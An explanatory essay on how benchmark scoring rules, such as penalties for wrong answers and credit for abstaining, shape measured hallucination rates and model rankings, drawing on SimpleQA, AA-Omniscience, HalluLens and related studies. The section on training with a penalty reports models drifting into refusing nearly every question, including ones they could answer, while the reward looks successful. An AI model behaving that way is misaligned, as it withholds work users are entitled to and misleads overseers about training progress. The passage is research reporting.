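The net score on AA-Omniscience uses λ = 1. Deducting half a point for a wrong answer, as its designers suggest for a future version, would lower the threshold to one third. The principle is much older than language models. In 1970, C. K. Chow analysed when a recognition system should decline to classify a case. India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT have also deducted points for wrong answers.

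Partial credit for abstaining creates the same incentive as a penalty for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention t and an error 0. If the model's answer has probability q of being correct, answering scores higher on average than abstaining when q is greater than t. Subtracting t from all three scores and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −λ, where λ = t/(1 − t). Kalai and colleagues used the partial-credit wording in their prompts because it is easier to understand. A small side test with the penalty wording suggested similar performance.

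If the prompt doesn't state the penalty for a wrong answer, no single answering policy suits every penalty. A model that answers whenever it is at least 60% sure does well at λ = 1 and badly at λ = 9. If the prompt states the penalty, the same model can adjust when it answers, and one model could be the best at every threshold. OpenAI's preprint calls this ability behavioural calibration and proposes checking it by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds. Behavioural calibration is a more promising candidate for a single property than a raw hallucination rate, because the result doesn't depend on an unstated penalty.

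### One inequality, several causes

Kalai and colleagues also explain mathematically where the errors come from. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, and they show that errors arise at this stage even if every document is true.

The argument connects writing statements to judging them. Take a collection in which half the statements are valid ones, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half are errors, drawn at random from all plausible errors. The task is to label each statement valid or not. A language model can do this without further training, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The statement counts as valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. With |V| for the number of valid statements, the theorem is

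generative error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

For birthdays |V|/|E| is small, since every person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the cut-off and their total probability in the training distribution. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions by scaling those probabilities up or down.

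The factor of two comes from comparing how often a false statement appears in the test with how often the model writes it. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The model accepts a statement only if it gives it a probability above the cut-off of 1/|E|, so it writes any false statement it accepts more than twice as often as the test contains it. The model can also wrongly reject valid statements by giving them too little probability. A calibrated model still gives the statements below the cut-off about the right total probability, so the probability missing from valid statements goes to false ones.

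When nothing in the training data distinguishes a right answer from a wrong one, the model can judge validity no better than chance. The misclassification rate is then about 50%, and the lower bound on the error rate approaches 100%. A model that answers everything with "I don't know" makes no errors, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, because it is badly calibrated (its δ is large). So the theorem doesn't imply that hallucination is inevitable in a finished product, where later training can teach the model to abstain.

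A model's error rate on arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, depends on how many of them the training data lacks. Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate them from the share of items seen exactly once in a sample, which is close to the probability that the next item will be new. Kalai and colleagues use this to show that a calibrated pretrained model's error rate on arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear once in training. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times.

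The exact bound also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. This is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and half a point for a billion, so the bound is informative only for large training sets. In a proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the example model remembers every fact it has seen and errs only on facts it never saw, so the result does not imply that models forget what they saw only once. The bound uses the facts seen once to estimate how common the unseen facts are.

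One inequality thus covers every kind of error, which might seem to support treating hallucination as one thing. But the misclassification rate can be high for quite different reasons, and Kalai and colleagues assign three familiar errors to different causes:

- Misspellings are rare because spelling has patterns that a good model can learn.
- Miscounting comes from a poor model of the task. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials out of ten. Language models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters awkward. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step and spells the word out, counts reliably.
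- Invented birthdays come from missing data. Spelling out the question doesn't help, because no amount of reasoning recovers a date that the model never saw.

OpenAI's preprint also attributes errors to computations that are too hard for any computer, questions unlike those in training, and falsehoods in the training data. A model could improve greatly on one of these without improving on the others.

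Hallucinations in the same category can also have different causes. An invented birthday and an invented book reference are both fabrications, but few publications should appear only once, since they are usually listed on authors' web pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists. Models are nevertheless notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suspect that the cause is a poor model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

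The theorem holds for any set of plausible errors that the training data doesn't contain, so it couldn't show that hallucination is a single trait. The same inequality would hold if the set contained only misspellings. Kalai and colleagues chose this abstract treatment to avoid disputes over what counts as a hallucination. Their stronger argument for a common cause is that accuracy scoring rewards a model for answering when it is uncertain, whatever caused the uncertainty.

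### Two answers and a consistency check

The experiment tests whether different scoring rules would encourage a developer to adopt a simple remedy for hallucination. Kalai and colleagues ran it in February 2026 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Wei and colleagues intended SimpleQA to favour models that leave a question alone when they aren't confident, but developers often report only accuracy on it. The procedure was as follows:

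1. The model answers each question twice, with no instruction about scoring. The average of the two answers' scores is the baseline.
2. For the remedy, the same model looks at the question and both answers and judges whether they are consistent. If they are, the first answer stands. If not, the system answers "I don't know".
3. GPT-4.1 grades every answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the researchers calculate the scores at different penalties.
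4. They repeat the procedure with the scoring rule in the prompt, at thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. At a threshold of 0 abstaining is pointless, so the model picks the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agree.

The table gives scores in points per hundred questions. Each cell shows the model's baseline score, followed by its score with the remedy. At λ = 0 the score is accuracy, and at λ = 1 it is the net score.

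| Model | Rule hidden, λ = 0 | Rule hidden, λ = 1 | Rule stated, λ = 0 | Rule stated, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

With the rule hidden, the remedy lowered every model's accuracy by between 3 and 13 points, so a developer judged on accuracy would have a reason to reject it. But it also reduced the share of wrong answers (the score at λ = 0 minus the score at λ = 1) from 28% to 9% for Gemini, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok and from 30% to 20% for Opus.

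When the models were told the scoring rule, the remedy raised every model's score at every penalty λ, including λ = 0. This main result supports the proposal to state scoring rules in existing benchmarks. However, the gains at λ = 0 are small and come from choosing the better of two answers, which is a different remedy from abstaining when the answers disagree.

Two models with nearly equal hallucination rates made errors that responded very differently to the same remedy. Gemini and Opus began with similar shares of wrong answers, 28% and 30%, but the remedy removed about two thirds of Gemini's errors and only a third of Opus's. Most of Opus's errors were evidently consistent, and asking twice can't expose a mistake that a model makes both times. A likely explanation is that Opus had already declined about a third of the questions unprompted, while the other three models declined between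 1% and 7%, so fewer of its remaining errors were guesses that might change when it was asked again. However, each model judged its own consistency, and some may have judged more leniently than others.

### What changed when the prompt stated the rule

Telling Opus to make its best guess raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%. The other models gained at most one point, because they were already answering nearly everything. A test that didn't state its scoring rule would have understated the share of questions Opus could answer correctly by nine points.

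At λ = 1, stating the rule raised the baseline scores by 3 points for Gemini, 7 for Opus, 13 for GPT-5 and 20 for Grok. Gemini led throughout, but the order of the other three reversed, from Opus, GPT-5, Grok with the rule hidden to Grok, GPT-5, Opus with the rule stated. The gaps between these three are small and the experiment wasn't designed to rank models, so the results don't show that Grok is more reliable than Opus. But Grok's 20-point gain was more than twice as large as any gap between the three.

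The models didn't adjust nearly enough at higher stakes. In all cases but one they abstained more as the threshold rose, but all four had negative baseline scores at λ = 3 and λ = 9, so a system that never answered would have beaten them. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of attempted answers were right at λ = 3, or fewer than 90% at λ = 9, although the prompt made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above that level. Kalai and colleagues describe this as strong overconfidence. The scores at λ = 3 were also negative with the rule hidden. The rounded figures in the table imply about −13 for Gemini and −92 for Grok.

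The clearest example is a separate run with o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, the two small OpenAI models that differed mainly in how often they abstained. The stated rule was λ = 0, under which the model should guess.

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, rule hidden | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, rule hidden | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, rule stated | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
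| GPT-5-mini, rule stated | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

With the rule hidden, o4-mini was more accurate. With the rule stated, GPT-5-mini was. Both differences are statistically significant (p < 0.01).

The share of wrong answers changed far more than accuracy did. Changing only the prompt raised GPT-5-mini's hallucination rate from 21% to 77% of all questions, from 57% to 78% of attempted questions, and from 25% to 98% of non-correct responses. The instruction to guess produced about 62 more attempts per hundred questions, about 6 of them right and 56 wrong, so most of the earlier abstentions had avoided wrong answers.

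o4-mini's figures barely moved, because it had been guessing all along. With the rule hidden, the two models' shares of wrong answers differed by 56 percentage points. Once both were guessing, the difference was less than 3 points. Nearly all of the original gap therefore came from their default policies on when to answer, and hardly any of it from what they knew.

A defender of the ordinary rate can reply that how a model answers by default is also a property of the model, and the one that matters most to users. Kalai and colleagues accept much of this, conceding that closed-rubric tests are closer to real use because people rarely specify how confident a model should be before it answers. A rate measured without a stated rule is therefore a legitimate description of default behaviour, but it can't separate what the model knows from how it responds when nobody has told it the penalty for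 an error. There is also no single neutral default to measure, since the prompt in one benchmark describes the test as a guessing game and the prompt in another includes a recommendation to admit ignorance.

An open-rubric test makes the examiner's preference explicit, but it also tests whether a model can act on a numerical instruction. To do well at t = 0.75, the model must estimate its chance of being right accurately and then follow the instruction. A poor score could come from a failure at either step, so the result still reflects more than one ability.

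### Limits and objections

Kalai and colleagues say that their experiment is not a controlled comparison of models. They used default settings, did no tuning and made no allowance for cost. The remedy requires two answers and a judgement instead of the usual single answer, so some of its advantage comes from extra computation. They chose it for simplicity, and other methods may work better or cost less. The three labels also don't cover hedged answers such as "I would guess", and they don't work well for a long answer with one mistake among twenty claims.

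OpenAI argues that better knowledge and web search alone will not eliminate hallucinations, because some questions have no available answer, whatever the model's size or tools. When a search finds nothing conclusive, accuracy scoring still rewards guessing.

A more serious objection is that models have learned to abstain more without any reform of benchmarks. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) supports changing the scoring but calls this the strongest objection to the idea that reform is necessary, noting that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all improved abstention through training for honesty. Ravikumar replies that other training makes abstention worse. Polina Kirichenko and colleagues tested models on 20 datasets and found that training them to reason made their abstention 24% worse on average, but this is thin evidence because the average comes from only two pairs of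 models. Ravikumar says the argument would change if training alone brought the error rate below 10% on a demanding test of abstention.

Opus's results in the *Nature* experiment support both sides. When the prompt contained no rule, the model declined to answer a third of the questions, so developers can evidently train models to abstain while popular benchmarks still reward guessing. But declining lowered its accuracy by nine points compared with its best guesses, which is the disincentive that Kalai and colleagues describe.

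Another worry is that heavy penalties would rank a system that never answers first, as they would have here at λ = 3 and λ = 9. Ravikumar accepts that such a ranking would be useless as a guide to ability and recommends publishing scores over a range of penalties. A model outscores a system that never answers whenever its accuracy on attempted questions exceeds the threshold, so these scores would show how large the penalty must be before each model stops being worth consulting.

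Rewarding abstention could also hide unequal service. A model might decline medical questions in Swahili far more often than the same questions in English. That is appropriate if it would get them wrong in Swahili, but not if it could answer them equally well in both languages. A single abstention rate doesn't show which is true. Ravikumar proposes reporting each group's abstention rate alongside its accuracy on attempted questions, with questions matched for difficulty across groups.

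## Re-scoring published results: how the penalty changes the ranking

Anyone can calculate a model's score at any penalty from the shares of questions it got right and wrong, without running the model again. If changing only the penalty reverses the order of two models, that order depends partly on the examiner's choice of penalty.

### Where two lines cross

With c and i again standing for the shares of right and wrong answers, a model's score at penalty λ is

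S(λ) = c − λi.

This is a straight line in λ. It starts at the model's accuracy when λ = 0, falls by i points for each unit of penalty, and reaches zero at λ = c/i. A model that never answers scores zero at every penalty, so any penalty above c/i makes the model score worse than if it had never answered.

Models A and B have the same score where c(A) − λi(A) = c(B) − λi(B), which gives

λ* = (c(A) − c(B)) / (i(A) − i(B)).

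When one model answers more questions than another, λ* is the number of extra right answers it gives for each extra wrong one. λ* is positive only if the model with more right answers also gives more wrong ones. A model with more right answers and fewer wrong ones than another ranks higher at every penalty.

On SimpleQA, o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-mini score the same when the penalty for a wrong answer is (24 − 22)/(75 − 26) = 0.041 times the credit for a right one, and o4-mini leads only if the penalty is smaller. Rounding in the published percentages could put the crossing point anywhere from 0.02 to 0.06, but few people would set the penalty that low.

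At the launch of AA-Omniscience, GPT-5 (high) got 39% of answers right and about 49% wrong, while Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% right and about 22% wrong. GPT-5 was therefore 23 points higher on right answers and 27.6 points higher on wrong ones (calculated before rounding), so the two models would tie at a penalty of 23/27.6, or about 0.83 points per wrong answer. AA-Omniscience deducts a full point, which puts Haiku ahead. With a half-point penalty, GPT-5 would lead by about 14 points to 5.

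Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, re-scored four public sets of results in this way. They found eight pairs of models that change places at some penalty below 2.3. They point out that lines with different slopes must cross somewhere, so only the location of a crossing is informative. (Some lines cross at a negative λ, which would reward errors, so a reversal at a usable penalty isn't guaranteed.) They single out the crossings at 0.041 and 0.83 as the informative ones, and both are below the λ = 1 that AA-Omniscience uses. A leaderboard with one fixed penalty therefore ranks some pairs of models in an order that other reasonable penalties would reverse.

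The same formula gives the full order of the four launch models at every penalty:

| Penalty λ | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.16 | Grok 4, GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus, Claude 4.5 Haiku |
| 0.16 to 0.36 | Grok 4, Opus, GPT-5, Haiku |
| 0.36 to 0.83 | Opus, Grok 4, GPT-5, Haiku |
| 0.83 to 1.34 | Opus, Grok 4, Haiku, GPT-5 |
| 1.34 to 2.25 | Opus, Haiku, Grok 4, GPT-5 |
| above 2.25 | Haiku, Opus, Grok 4, GPT-5 |

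Haiku's climb from last place to first matters less than it seems to. All four models score below zero once λ exceeds 1.17, so every model in the last row would score higher by answering nothing. Even at the 0.83 crossing, the score is already about −2, so anyone who penalizes errors enough to prefer Haiku to GPT-5 would do better to consult neither on questions this hard. The o4-mini crossing matters more in practice, because both models score about 21 there and are worth consulting.

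### What counts as an error, and what counts as declining

Testers have to decide what goes into the shares of right and wrong answers that the formula uses. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) tested three commercial products that search a customer's documents and pass what they find to a language model. They collected one web document for each of 1,000 questions from the revised SimpleQA, loaded the same documents into each product, and asked every question three times. They deducted 4 points for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile only above 80% confidence, and then recalculated the scores with other penalties. They did not give the products the scoring rule.

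| Product | Accuracy | Abstained | Score at λ = 1 | λ = 4 | λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 91.6 | 79.3 | 58.8 |
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 92.5 | 86.2 | 75.7 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 84.0 | 76.7 | 64.5 |

Gemini has the highest accuracy, but OpenAI leads at every penalty shown. Gemini and CustomGPT.ai swap ranks at about λ = 5.6. When the products answered, 97% to 98% of their answers were correct.

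These scores depend on an unusual definition of an error used by do Rosario and colleagues. For 18 of the questions, the collected document turned out not to contain the answer. They call these questions canaries and count any answer to them as wrong, even a true one, because a product that is supposed to answer from the customer's documents should have declined. Gemini answered 53 of its 54 canary trials, and 33 of those answers were true.

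Counting the true canary answers as correct changes the ranking more than many changes to the penalty would. The penalty at which CustomGPT.ai overtakes Gemini rises from about 5.6 to about 13, so Gemini stays ahead even at λ = 9. OpenAI overtakes Gemini only at a penalty of nearly 2, so Gemini would lead at λ = 1. A company that wants answers only from its own files would count the canary answers as errors, while a user who just wants the truth would count them as correct. An error count that includes canaries combines false statements with true but unsupported ones, and the ranking depends on whether the unsupported ones should count as errors.

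The evidence for the ranking is also limited. At λ = 4, only OpenAI's lead over CustomGPT.ai is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the gap between Gemini and CustomGPT.ai could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). The OpenAI and Gemini products received the instruction on how to decline, but CustomGPT.ai did not because of an oversight. The three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, but their product came last of the three at the penalty they chose.

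Testers also have to decide what counts as declining. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks such as cancelling a flight. Each of the 263 tasks had two versions, one that the agent should carry out and one that it should refuse or query, for instance because the instructions contradict each other. An agent got credit for a task only if it handled both versions correctly.

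In 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have declined, it took no harmful action but never told the user that anything was wrong. Liu and colleagues count this as a failure because it gives the user nothing to act on. When they re-scored the runs with half credit for silent inaction, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.958 with the original. With full credit, the correlation fell to 0.809. Claude Opus 4.7, which was silent least often, dropped from a tie for first place to fifth. Kimi K2.5, which was silent in 37.6% of its runs, gained 24 points.

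This check keeps the penalty for an error fixed and changes only the credit for one kind of behaviour. The ranking of the models still changes, so publishing scores at several penalties would not show all of the examiner's decisions.

### Telling the models beforehand

Re-scoring assumes that the models would have given the same answers under the new rule. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) avoided this assumption by stating each rule in the prompt. It tested 31 models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions each from ARC (school science), MMLU (college subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate subjects), using ordinary accuracy and six marking schemes from education. The table gives each scheme's rank correlation with ordinary accuracy on ARC. The first row is a control that changed the wording of the instructions but not the scoring.

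| Scheme | What the model does | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded instructions | picks an answer, as usual | 0.93 |
| Negative marking | picks an answer or abstains, and loses points for errors | 0.94 |
| Confidence-based marking | states low, medium or high confidence, which sets the stakes | 0.95 |
| Point allocation | gives a probability for each option | 0.86 |
| Answer until correct | tries again after each wrong answer | 0.86 |
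| Elimination, with or without a penalty | lists the options it thinks are wrong | 0.80 |

Negative marking affected the models about as much as a change of wording did. This penalty is very mild, however, so the result doesn't show that penalties hardly matter. With n options, a wrong answer loses 1/(n − 1) of a point, so blind guessing scores zero on average. For four options, λ is one third and the confidence threshold for answering is 25%, the same as the chance of guessing correctly. A model that knows anything about the question should answer it, so the scheme gives models little reason to abstain.

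The models' scores on ARC are also close together. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 12th place to 22nd under negative marking, but only 1.3 percentage points of accuracy separate those two places in the ordinary ranking. On the much harder SuperGPQA, GPT-5 came first under every scoring scheme.

The researchers treat low correlations as a sign that a scheme tests a different ability. Some of the changes in ranking look more like trouble with the answer format. Llama 3.1 70B got 88.5% of the ARC questions right under ordinary scoring but scored zero when it had to give probabilities. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 86.3% to 94.0% under negative marking. Re-scoring the same answers can't raise a score, since c − λi can't be larger than c, so the model must have answered differently. The reworded control alone raised its accuracy to 91.4%.

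Re-scoring old answers shows how a model would have scored under a given penalty for errors when it answered as it ordinarily does. This is the right calculation for a product whose users never mention the stakes, but it can't predict how the model would score if the prompt stated them. In the *Nature* experiment, stating the scoring rule was enough to reverse the order of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini.

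A model that adapted perfectly would choose the best cut-off for answering at each penalty, and could choose never to answer. Its score wouldn't follow a straight line either, but would fall less and less steeply as the penalty rose and never drop below zero. The distance between this curve and a model's actual scores would show how much the model loses by judging badly when to answer.

Stating the rule tests whether a model can adapt to it, but the wording of the prompt can affect the results more than the penalty does. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave short factual questions to 12 versions of small open models, using the partial-credit wording from Kalai and colleagues. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage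 points when the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, although a higher threshold should lead models to abstain more. A tester who tried only one threshold could have mistaken the high abstention rate for evidence that the models were following the rule.

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, found something similar in larger models. They removed the correct option from mathematics questions, so that abstaining was the only sensible reply. GPT-5-mini still picked one of the remaining options about 13% of the time on questions it had reliably solved before, whether the stated penalty was half a point, one point or two. That figure rose to 23.5% when the prompt left out the explicit instruction to abstain if no option was valid. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models hardly changed their behaviour even when the prompt told them to use their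 own confidence to decide whether to answer, and their scores became strongly negative at high penalties.

The four leading models in the *Nature* experiment mostly abstained more as the threshold rose, so this insensitivity isn't universal. But a change in ranking after the prompt states a rule doesn't show that the models responded to the size of the penalty. To show that, a tester has to keep the wording fixed and vary only the number.

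### One penalty, the whole curve, or a penalty for each use

The main argument for one fixed penalty is that readers can compare this year's models with last year's, and nobody can pick the penalty after seeing the results. Do Rosario and colleagues published their scores at four penalties, but a less open vendor in their position could have published only the scores at λ = 9, where its own product moves from third place to second. The usual choice of λ = 1 is also easy to interpret, but it is still a judgement about how much errors should count, and so is plain accuracy, which sets the penalty at zero.

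Publishing the score at every penalty avoids having to choose one. For re-scored answers, this takes only two numbers, the share right and the share wrong. Testing a rule stated in the prompt takes more work because the models have to answer again at every penalty. Averaging re-scored results over several penalties is equivalent to choosing a single penalty, because the score changes in a straight line as the penalty rises. For example, the average over penalties of 1, 2, 4 and 9 is exactly the score at λ = 4, though readers may not notice that the penalty has been fixed.

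To choose a model from the curve, a buyer has to set the penalty according to how the model will be used. If a right answer saves an employee ten minutes and a wrong one takes forty minutes to correct, λ is 4. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives each request its own confidence threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, the penalty for a wrong answer is about 5.7 times the credit for a right one.

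Few organisations can estimate that ratio precisely, and it may vary from one question to the next. But often they only need to know whether it is above or below the value at which two systems swap places. GPT-5-thinking-mini ranks above o4-mini at almost any realistic penalty for errors. Choosing between Gemini and CustomGPT.ai is harder, since a buyer would have to know whether an error does more than 5.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good, and whether a true answer from outside the documents counts as an error.

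It would probably be best to publish both shares for every model, so that buyers can apply their own penalty, and to include a league table for readers who want one, using a penalty announced in advance.

### Training on the penalty

A penalty that works well for scoring can fail as a training signal. Che and colleagues show, mathematically and in experiments, that a model trained by reinforcement learning (adjusting it towards behaviour that earns reward) can drift towards refusing everything when it gets +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Their analysis requires three conditions: answering every question would lose points on average, abstaining is a separate action that the model chooses during training, and the decision to answer depends on a limited signal shared by all questions, so that pressure to decline hard questions spreads to easy ones. As answering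 becomes rare, both the reward and the usual safeguard that keeps a model near its starting point push it less and less to answer again. Meanwhile the average reward rises towards zero, so the training looks successful. In three runs with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the typical probability of answering fell from about 100% to under 1% within ten training steps, on questions that the model still got right at least 94% of the time when forced to answer. The collapse isn't always permanent. A larger model also collapsed but recovered after more than 6,000 steps, and in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) abstention on easy logic puzzles briefly reached 97% before settling. Che and colleagues propose making the model answer every question in training and report its confidence, rewarding it for both correct answers and accurate confidence, and applying the penalty's threshold only when people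 use the model.

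## HalluLens and outdated facts: what an answer is checked against

Testers must decide what makes an answer wrong before they can penalise it. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from Meta, who governs Pennsylvania in 2024. It named Tom Wolf, who was still governor in September 2022, when they take the model's training data to end. The answer matches that data but was out of date by 2024, because Josh Shapiro took office in January 2023.

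Researchers disagree about whether an outdated answer is a hallucination. On AA-Omniscience it would be incorrect, because Jackson and colleagues check answers against authoritative sources. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists outdated knowledge among the causes of hallucination. In *HalluLens* (2025), Bang, Ji and colleagues argue that such an answer is a factual error but not a hallucination.

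### Training data, prompt and world

Bang and colleagues define a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or the text in the prompt. Factuality is agreement with the world, whether or not the model had access to the answer. In their example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 gives Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. That answer became false after the 2024 Paris games, but it isn't a hallucination because it is consistent with the training data.

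HalluLens separates hallucination from factual error mainly because the two need different remedies. Declining to answer when unsure reduces a model's hallucinations but does not add to its knowledge, whereas a web search can supply newer facts. The paper also points out that people can dispute what is true in the world, while the training data and the prompt at least provide a definite reference.

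They then divide hallucinations into two categories:

- An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, and the prompt neither supports nor refutes it. An example is a description of a bookshop that doesn't exist.
- An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the prompt or lacks support in it, such as a summary that reverses what an article reported.

Earlier researchers used "extrinsic" for additions that a source text couldn't confirm, but here the reference is the training data.

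Under these definitions, an answer's category depends on the prompt. If a user pastes in an article about Governor Shapiro and the model still answers "Wolf", the answer is an intrinsic hallucination. If the user pastes in an article from 2021 and asks whom it names as governor, "Wolf" is correct and "Shapiro" would be an intrinsic hallucination.

Agreement with the training data is hard to establish because the data contain text from many years. Bang and colleagues don't count a statement as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. The data include articles from 2014 that call Wolf's predecessor, Tom Corbett, the governor, so by that rule the answer "Corbett" wouldn't count as a hallucination either.

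The wording of the question also matters. Pennsylvania allows its governors only two consecutive terms, and Wolf's second was due to end in January 2023. "Wolf" therefore agrees with the 2022 data if the question is who the governor is, but arguably contradicts them if the question is who governs in 2024. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) collects cases in which a model has learned the newer office-holder's name but gives the former one's unless the prompt refers to time.

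### The HalluLens tasks

Outsiders can't search the training data of commercial models, so Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, on the assumption that most advanced models have trained on it. Their PreciseWikiQA task has 5,000 short closed-book questions, which a program generates afresh for each evaluation:

1. It sorts good-quality Wikipedia pages into ten levels of difficulty, using each page's importance in the encyclopedia as a guide to how often its content appears in training data, and draws 500 pages from each level.
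2. A language model writes a question from one randomly chosen section of each page.
3. In a separate step, the model answers the question from the same passage. If the passage doesn't contain the answer, it writes another question, and the program drops questions with answers longer than ten words.
4. The tested model answers without the passage, and Llama-3.1-70B grades the result.

The team checked a sample of the reference answers and found that 97.2% were correct. Fresh questions make it hard for developers to train on the test, and the scores still varied little, with an average standard deviation of about one percentage point over three runs.

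The questions change, but they are always based on the same source pages, which come from a collection published in 2023. If a question about a sitting governor passed screening, a 2022 model that answered "Wolf" would be marked as hallucinating, contrary to the definition the benchmark is meant to apply. A model trained years later could also be marked wrong for naming a newer governor.

The LongWiki task has 250 prompts that each call for a reply of at least a paragraph. A language model splits each reply into separate claims and checks them against Wikipedia passages. Other tests of long answers check claims with web search, but Bang and colleagues avoid it because it would compare the claims with today's facts rather than with the training data. Another task, NonExistentRefusal, asks about invented animals, products and businesses.

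HalluLens recommends three existing benchmarks for intrinsic hallucination. The HHEM leaderboard tests summaries of news articles, and ANAH 2.0 tests answers based on accurate documents. FaithEval supplies documents that lack the answer, contradict one another or contradict common knowledge. These tests don't generate new reference answers automatically, because a model writing them might also misread the documents.

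### Refusal rates and error rates

PreciseWikiQA's hallucination rate is the share of attempted questions that the model answered wrongly. Bang and colleagues separately report a "false refusal" rate, the share of all questions that the model declined. The table shows results for five of their 13 models, and its fourth column is calculated from the second and third.

| Model | Declined | Wrong, share of attempted questions | Wrong, share of all questions | Correct, share of all questions |
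|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 57% | 27% | 12% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 45% | 43% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 48% | 8% | 9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 57% | 56% | 24% | 19% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1% | 76% | 75% | 24% |

How often a model refuses to answer is a poor guide to how reliable its remaining answers are. Of the 13 models, Mistral-Nemo refused least and Llama-3.1-8B refused most, but Llama-3.1-405B had the lowest error rate when it answered. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B were wrong about equally often when they answered, although GPT-4o refused 4% of the questions and Llama-3.1-8B refused 83%. Claude 3 Sonnet refused as often as Llama-3.1-405B but was wrong twice as often when it answered.

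GPT-4o scores higher than Llama-3.1-405B when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about two thirds of a point, and lower when the penalty is larger.

Many of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals were probably sensible, since about half the answers it gave were wrong and it would presumably have done worse on the questions it declined. Bang and colleagues call the refusals false because the answers should have been in the training data, but a model doesn't retain everything it was trained on.

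The two Wikipedia tasks rank the 13 models in only partly similar orders. The rank correlation between errors per attempt on the short questions and the share of unsupported claims in the long answers is about 0.62, calculated from the published results. Llama-3.1-405B drops from first place on the short questions to fourth on the long answers, and Claude 3 Haiku rises from sixth to second. Refusals probably explain part of the difference. Llama-3.1-405B declined 57% of the short questions, presumably including many it would have got wrong, but only 9% of the long prompts.

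The order changes again when answers are checked against a supplied text. On the HHEM leaderboard in December 2024, GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 1.5% and Llama-3.1-405B had 3.9%, the reverse of their order on short questions. Most leading models scored below 5% there, so the gap is small and the test no longer separates strong models well.

### TruthfulQA and answer keys that age

Surveys often list TruthfulQA, a 2022 test of questions that invite common misconceptions, as a hallucination benchmark. Bang and colleagues argue that it tests factuality instead. Many of the errors it exposes are human falsehoods that the model learned from its training data, and under Bang and colleagues' definition, a model that repeats one isn't hallucinating.

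They also argue that the test is no longer useful because its questions have leaked into training data, and that some of its reference answers are wrong or disputable. One reference answer is that recreational cannabis is illegal in every Asian country, but Thailand decriminalised cannabis for a time after the test came out, and the question didn't mention recreational use. Another is that "WIKI" doesn't stand for anything, so a model loses the point if it explains that the word comes from Hawaiian.

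The usual scoring method can also mislead. The tester looks up which of several options the model gives the highest probability, instead of reading an answer it writes, and an option may score highly because its tone is familiar. When Bang and colleagues reviewed the questions that Llama-3.1-405B got wrong under this method, they found more than 200, about a quarter of the test, on which it could have been right. Other reviewers might be stricter, since Meta makes that model and also employed members of the team, but readers can check the examples.

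The answer key for the cannabis question had gone out of date, which is common. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, picked out the time-sensitive questions in five popular benchmarks and looked up the current answers in July 2025. The reference answer was outdated for 24% of these questions in Natural Questions, 28% in SelfAware, 37% in both TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, and 64% in BoolQ. SelfAware's key, for instance, still listed China as the most populous country, although India has overtaken it.

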